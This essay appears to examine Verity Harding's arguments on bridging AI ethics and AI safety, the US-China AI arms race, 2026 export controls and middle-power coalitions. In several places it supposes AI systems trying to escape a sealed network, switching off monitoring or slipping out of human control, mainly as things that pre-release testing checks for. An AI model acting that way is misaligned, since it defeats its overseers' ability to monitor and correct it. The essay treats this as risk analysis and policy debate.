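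The link to Warnock is an inference, and neither Harding, in the summary of her book, nor Stix and Maas make it. Parts of the story fit well. Marshall and McLaren disagreed about embryo research but both supported licensed IVF. Habgood came to support the bill because he thought an embryo's moral value grows gradually as it develops, while McLaren based her case on the absence of a nervous system. The 14-day limit fits less well, because the committee's majority outvoted Marshall and he never accepted the limit.

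Both communities could support independent testing of AI models, even if neither thinks the other's problem is important. Suppose a law required companies to let approved outsiders test a general-purpose model before release. One team sends the model 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If it recommends 300 applicants with one set of names and 240 with the other, the second group is 20% less likely to be recommended for no good reason. Another team gives the model a task inside a sealed computer network and checks whether it tries to break out or switch off the monitoring. The teams need different skills, but both need access before release, the right to publish what they find, and a regulator who can delay the product.

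The two literatures already overlap here. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers' topics by hand and found that both fields include work on ways to audit AI systems and concerns about unreliable benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models). One of the two researchers did the sorting alone, from titles and abstracts, so the finding is better evidence of shared subjects than of shared conclusions.

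Stix and Maas also describe how such agreements can fail. An agreement can break down as AI changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. A quick deal can also end a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, people may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas contrast this with a certification scheme that specifies the tests a product must pass. By that standard, Harding's democratic values for AI are still too vague, and the 14-day limit is a good model because any inspector could check it.

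### Two other ways to handle the divide

Jess Whittlestone reached a position close to Harding's from the other side of the debate. When she spoke to TIME in 2023, she was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. She takes existential risk seriously but finds the distinction between near-term and long-term risks unhelpful. In a paper with Carina Prunkl, she argued that people should instead say which of four things they disagree about: how capable the AI systems are, how soon and for how long their effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be. Biased hiring software and an uncontrollable machine differ on all four, but mass-produced AI propaganda falls between them and doesn't clearly fit either label.

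Whittlestone accepts that the two sets of risks sometimes compete, but thinks they often call for the same remedies, such as "more scrutiny of tech companies". Before the Bletchley summit, she urged British officials to include AI ethics experts. She also worried that attention to extreme risks had perhaps "gone too far", at the expense of inequality, disinformation and concentrated power. Harding's complaint is very similar, but she also claims that extinction will not happen, which Whittlestone does not. Harding could keep most of her policy without that claim.

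In March 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh described four ways of handling the divide. People can try to discredit the other side, refuse to discuss the disagreement, or share a venue while pursuing separate agendas. They can also attempt "critical bridging", which means stating openly where they disagree and working together on shared problems, for example by designing tests jointly. Harding's 2023 essay is closest to discrediting the other side, though milder than the worst examples, since she grants that her opponents' fears are sincere. The Partnership's separate working groups look more like a shared venue. The joint testing law would count as bridging only if the two teams helped design each other's tests, or at least argued about them.

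Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers more over time, although they suspect that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. They also concede that they left out the conflicts most likely to prevent bridging between the two fields, including those in which one side can gain only if the other loses.

### Which risk gets the money first

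Funding is one of those conflicts. The testing law doesn't set how many testers should look for bias and how many for attempts to escape. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) estimates that Open Philanthropy has spent $336 million on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AlgorithmWatch argues that treating superintelligence as inevitable gives questions such as democratic governance and corporate accountability lower priority. Harding regards the contest for money as zero-sum, so she can hardly argue that a shared process would end it.

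Harding can reasonably reply that people can divide a budget without agreeing on which danger is greater, as governments do every year when they fund both hospitals and armies. The two teams would also share much of the cost of testing, since they would use the same regulator and the same access to models, which would leave less money to dispute. A legislature could split the rest equally at first and adjust the split as results came in. More money would go to bias if models kept failing the bias test and never tried to leave the sealed network, and more would go to safety if they began to escape.

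The Warnock inquiry is a weaker guide to this last step. Warnock told the Lords in 2002 that whether an early embryo is a person was "a matter of decision", and that probability and discovery were irrelevant to it. But whether an AI system could escape human control depends on facts that voting can't change. Voters are entitled to decide how much to spend on that risk, but if they badly misjudge how likely it is, they will also divide the money badly.

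## Harding's criticism of the AI arms race, and what it shares with both communities

In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) called the idea of an AI arms race between the US and China "too reductive", because it leaves out Japan, Africa and the ties between Britain, Canada and France. But The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI* quotes her as saying there is "some truth" to it.

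In June 2026 she made her objection the theme of an anthology from AIxGEO, her project at Cambridge. The contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) include the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro. (WIRED calls the book *Reframing the AI Arms Race*.) According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary, also titled *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI but objects to what leaders do once they believe one country must win.

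In passages that Computer Weekly quotes, Harding argues that AI has no finish line, so leaders who think they are racing follow one rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She went further in the BCG Henderson Institute podcast *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, saying of the arms race that "we're making it true by using the analogy".

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) support Harding's point about the finish line, arguing that a lead in AI seldom lasts because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept quiet about how it worked, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model four months later. Leads in chipmaking equipment have lasted much longer. A lead in AI might also last if models began to improve themselves and the gains compounded, though Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing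 returns. Harding argues that even if one country could achieve dominance, nationalism would not make AI safer.

### Why people began to talk about a race

Harding gave Khalili, her interviewer at WIRED, two main causes. One was "a sincerely-held belief that the technology was dangerous", at least in the wrong hands, which led some people to conclude that democracies should "hold the keys". The other was a campaign against regulation, whose supporters warned that rules for American companies would let China win.

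The first cause is that worry about safety becomes a reason for rivalry. Someone who thinks advanced AI could do terrible harm will ask who is going to build it. If an authoritarian government might, it seems safer for democracies to build it first and deny their rivals the necessary chips. Chinese officials then have a reason to speed up, and their efforts seem to confirm the original fear. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like threats to the other.

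Anthropic, for example, stresses AI safety at home while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for export controls so that the US wins the race (Fortune, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes a statement from May in which Anthropic urged American policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Such a lead could help safety by giving a company time to stop and test its models, but only if the company is willing to give up some of the lead. Some people who fear severe harm from AI reject Amodei's reasoning altogether. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his view of the world "childish" and argues for a stronger United Nations instead.

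Plenty of evidence supports the second cause. Ferguson describes Leading the Future, a political fund backed by an OpenAI co-founder, which raised more than $125 million in a year and warns that AI rules would give China "global AI superiority". In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary testing of new models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

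Harding also told Khalili that the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine helped the idea spread. These events cannot fully explain its spread, because she was already complaining about the idea in August 2020. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), her colleague Diane Coyle suggests that the idea also comes from the real fight for market share between the leading American and Chinese companies, which people project onto their countries.

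Harding thinks the big laboratories encourage this. By presenting AI as uniquely new and powerful, she says, they suggest that "only we should be in charge of the solution". Ferguson is similarly suspicious of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic described the arrangement as a precaution, but he sees it as a threat to the company's rivals. A company that believed its model was dangerous would also restrict access, so Glasswing doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

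### The June 2026 export controls

The excessive government control that Harding predicts looked unlikely in the US in spring 2026. The White House had told Congress not to create an AI regulator, and Ferguson puts the budget of the federal centre for AI standards at $10 million, less than a top laboratory pays one senior researcher.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although Trump's June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

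Khalili writes that Harding sees the export controls as a symptom of the arms-race framing and as evidence that a worst case is taking shape. That is his summary. In the published exchange, he mentions the withdrawal as a reason for Europe to worry about depending on American technology, and she replies "Yes, definitely" before turning to cooperation. (WIRED dates the interview to early June, but this question must have come after the 12th.)

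The episode supports her prediction better than her short answer does. It also resolves an apparent contradiction in her account, that people invoke China to prevent regulation but end up with too much government. Without general rules, officials could still intervene, and they used a tool designed for foreign trade against one company. AI safety researchers who want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model might welcome this power but still object to its use without published tests.

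A statement by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, is also direct evidence that racing can weaken safety. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which ranks alignment, one of AI safety's central problems, below speed. Harding is less absolute than Arbel and Tokson, who call speed "incompatible with caution". She told Khalili that fierce competition and safe development can go together, but that the language of a race makes calm planning harder.

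### A coalition of middle powers

Harding wants smaller countries to bargain together so that they don't become "vassal states" of the US or China. Her example is a coalition of Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK. India would bring its size, the UK its researchers and start-ups, and Canada its critical minerals. She argues that even the US and China cannot make everything AI requires, so other countries have more leverage than they think. She still wants Europe and the UK to build some capacity of their own.

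Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good*, doubts that a coalition of middle powers would last, because these countries have historically lacked a shared ideology. More modest cooperation has better prospects. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends partnerships in which each country contributes what it does best. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers could together preserve some choice over their technology, though none can match the US or China alone.

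Harding's colleague Aleksei Turobov thinks much of the cooperation is already under way. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) draws on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the UN, NATO and the African Union. The researchers kept finding the same priorities, including accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers to adapt. The prevailing view had led them to expect a split along geopolitical lines. Governments can mean very different things by "accountability", however, so agreeing on priorities is still far from agreeing on rules. The priorities Turobov names come mostly from AI ethics and don't include loss of control.

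A coalition without the superpowers would help least against loss of control. If a system built in California or Beijing escaped its makers' control, people in Canada and India would be in as much danger as anyone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against this, but adds that it needs the support of the US and China.

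### The Outer Space Treaty

Harding's favourite precedent, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, included the superpowers. It made space exploration "the province of all mankind" two years before anyone walked on the Moon. Monocle notes that the treaty still bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it allows other military activity. Harding considers this narrowness a strength, because the negotiators settled what they could and left a foundation for others to build on. They acted before anyone had much to lose from restrictions on the technology, as did those who set Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research.

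In 2020 she also conceded that the treaty takes no account of private companies such as SpaceX and probably won't last as a framework. That is a serious weakness in a model for AI, since private companies build nearly all the leading systems. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of *AI Needs You*, Chesterman (2025) calls the book's examples "curious" for this reason. He points out that Elon Musk, a leading figure in AI, now dominates the American space programme. He also notes that Harding credits the treaty to exceptional leadership by three US presidents, and he sees little prospect of such leadership under Trump.

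The space race is also an awkward replacement for the arms race because the White House uses it to call for competition. Its AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, says America must win the AI race just like it "won the space race". Harding is thinking of the treaty, while the White House is thinking of the Moon landing, so changing the metaphor would not by itself make anyone more cooperative.

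### Would different language slow the race?

Ferguson thinks there are two real races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the US and China, and calls both "barely controlled". In his view, only money and physical limits, such as the supply of advanced chips and electricity, hold them back. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, which would be true whatever people called the competition, and he fears that China may try to take control of the island's supply before America's advantage grows.

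But even in Ferguson's account, language matters. He thinks press reports exaggerated AI's importance in the American bombing of Iran but almost certainly frightened America's adversaries. He also thinks Beijing has good reason to feel insecure when Washington's declared strategy is "global AI dominance". If boasts and exaggeration can make a rival more fearful, more careful language could somewhat reduce that fear. Harding's more modest claim, that race talk makes an unavoidable competition worse, therefore holds up better than her claim that the talk makes the arms race real.

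Ferguson is also a counterexample to Harding's fear that military comparisons rule out cooperation. He compares AI to nuclear weapons at length to argue for détente, and wants the US and China to agree on arms control and limit the spread of models as capable as Mythos. The Cold War arms race did produce treaties, including Harding's favourite. She would probably be less keen on his other proposal, that companies stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, because it would leave the technology in fewer hands.

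The National Institute for Public Policy argues against any such agreement, because American companies would have to obey it while China cheated. This is a strong objection to a treaty that nobody can verify, and an AI treaty would be hard to verify. Chesterman observes that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and expects neither to be true of AI weapons. The objection is much weaker against the small joint projects Harding wants to start with, on problems such as disease and food security, because a partner who cheated would gain little.

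### What each community can use

Harding addresses her call for cooperation to countries and AI laboratories. When she told Khalili that people must keep exercising the "muscle" of cooperation or it will wither, she was talking about nationalism and competition between companies. This is at most indirect evidence that she wants AI ethics and AI safety researchers to reconcile. Still, people from both fields have reasons to oppose the AI arms race.

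Roy Austin, who directs the AI initiative at Howard University's law school, makes the AI ethics case in the anthology. He warns that racing erodes civil rights and entrenches inequality, and he wants excluded communities to design AI themselves. The American AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", is some evidence for his view, since it called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks.

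Katja Grace, who works on AI risk, has a different worry. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that companies and countries are racing but doubts that racing is in their interest. She compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

Suppose, to illustrate her argument, that a government values being first at 100 points and losing control of AI at minus 1,000. If rushing raises its chance of being first by 20 percentage points, it gains about 20 points on average. Rushing is then a bad bet, even for a purely selfish government, if it also raises the chance of losing control by more than about two percentage points.

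Harding can use only a weaker form of this argument because she treats extinction as a distraction. She does not dismiss every loss of control, and in 2020 she wrote of keeping AI "under meaningful human control". But if losing control could mean extinction, a government might count the loss as 10,000 points instead of 1,000, and an extra fifth of a percentage point of risk would be enough to make racing foolish. This stronger form of the argument is the most likely to persuade a government that cares only about itself.
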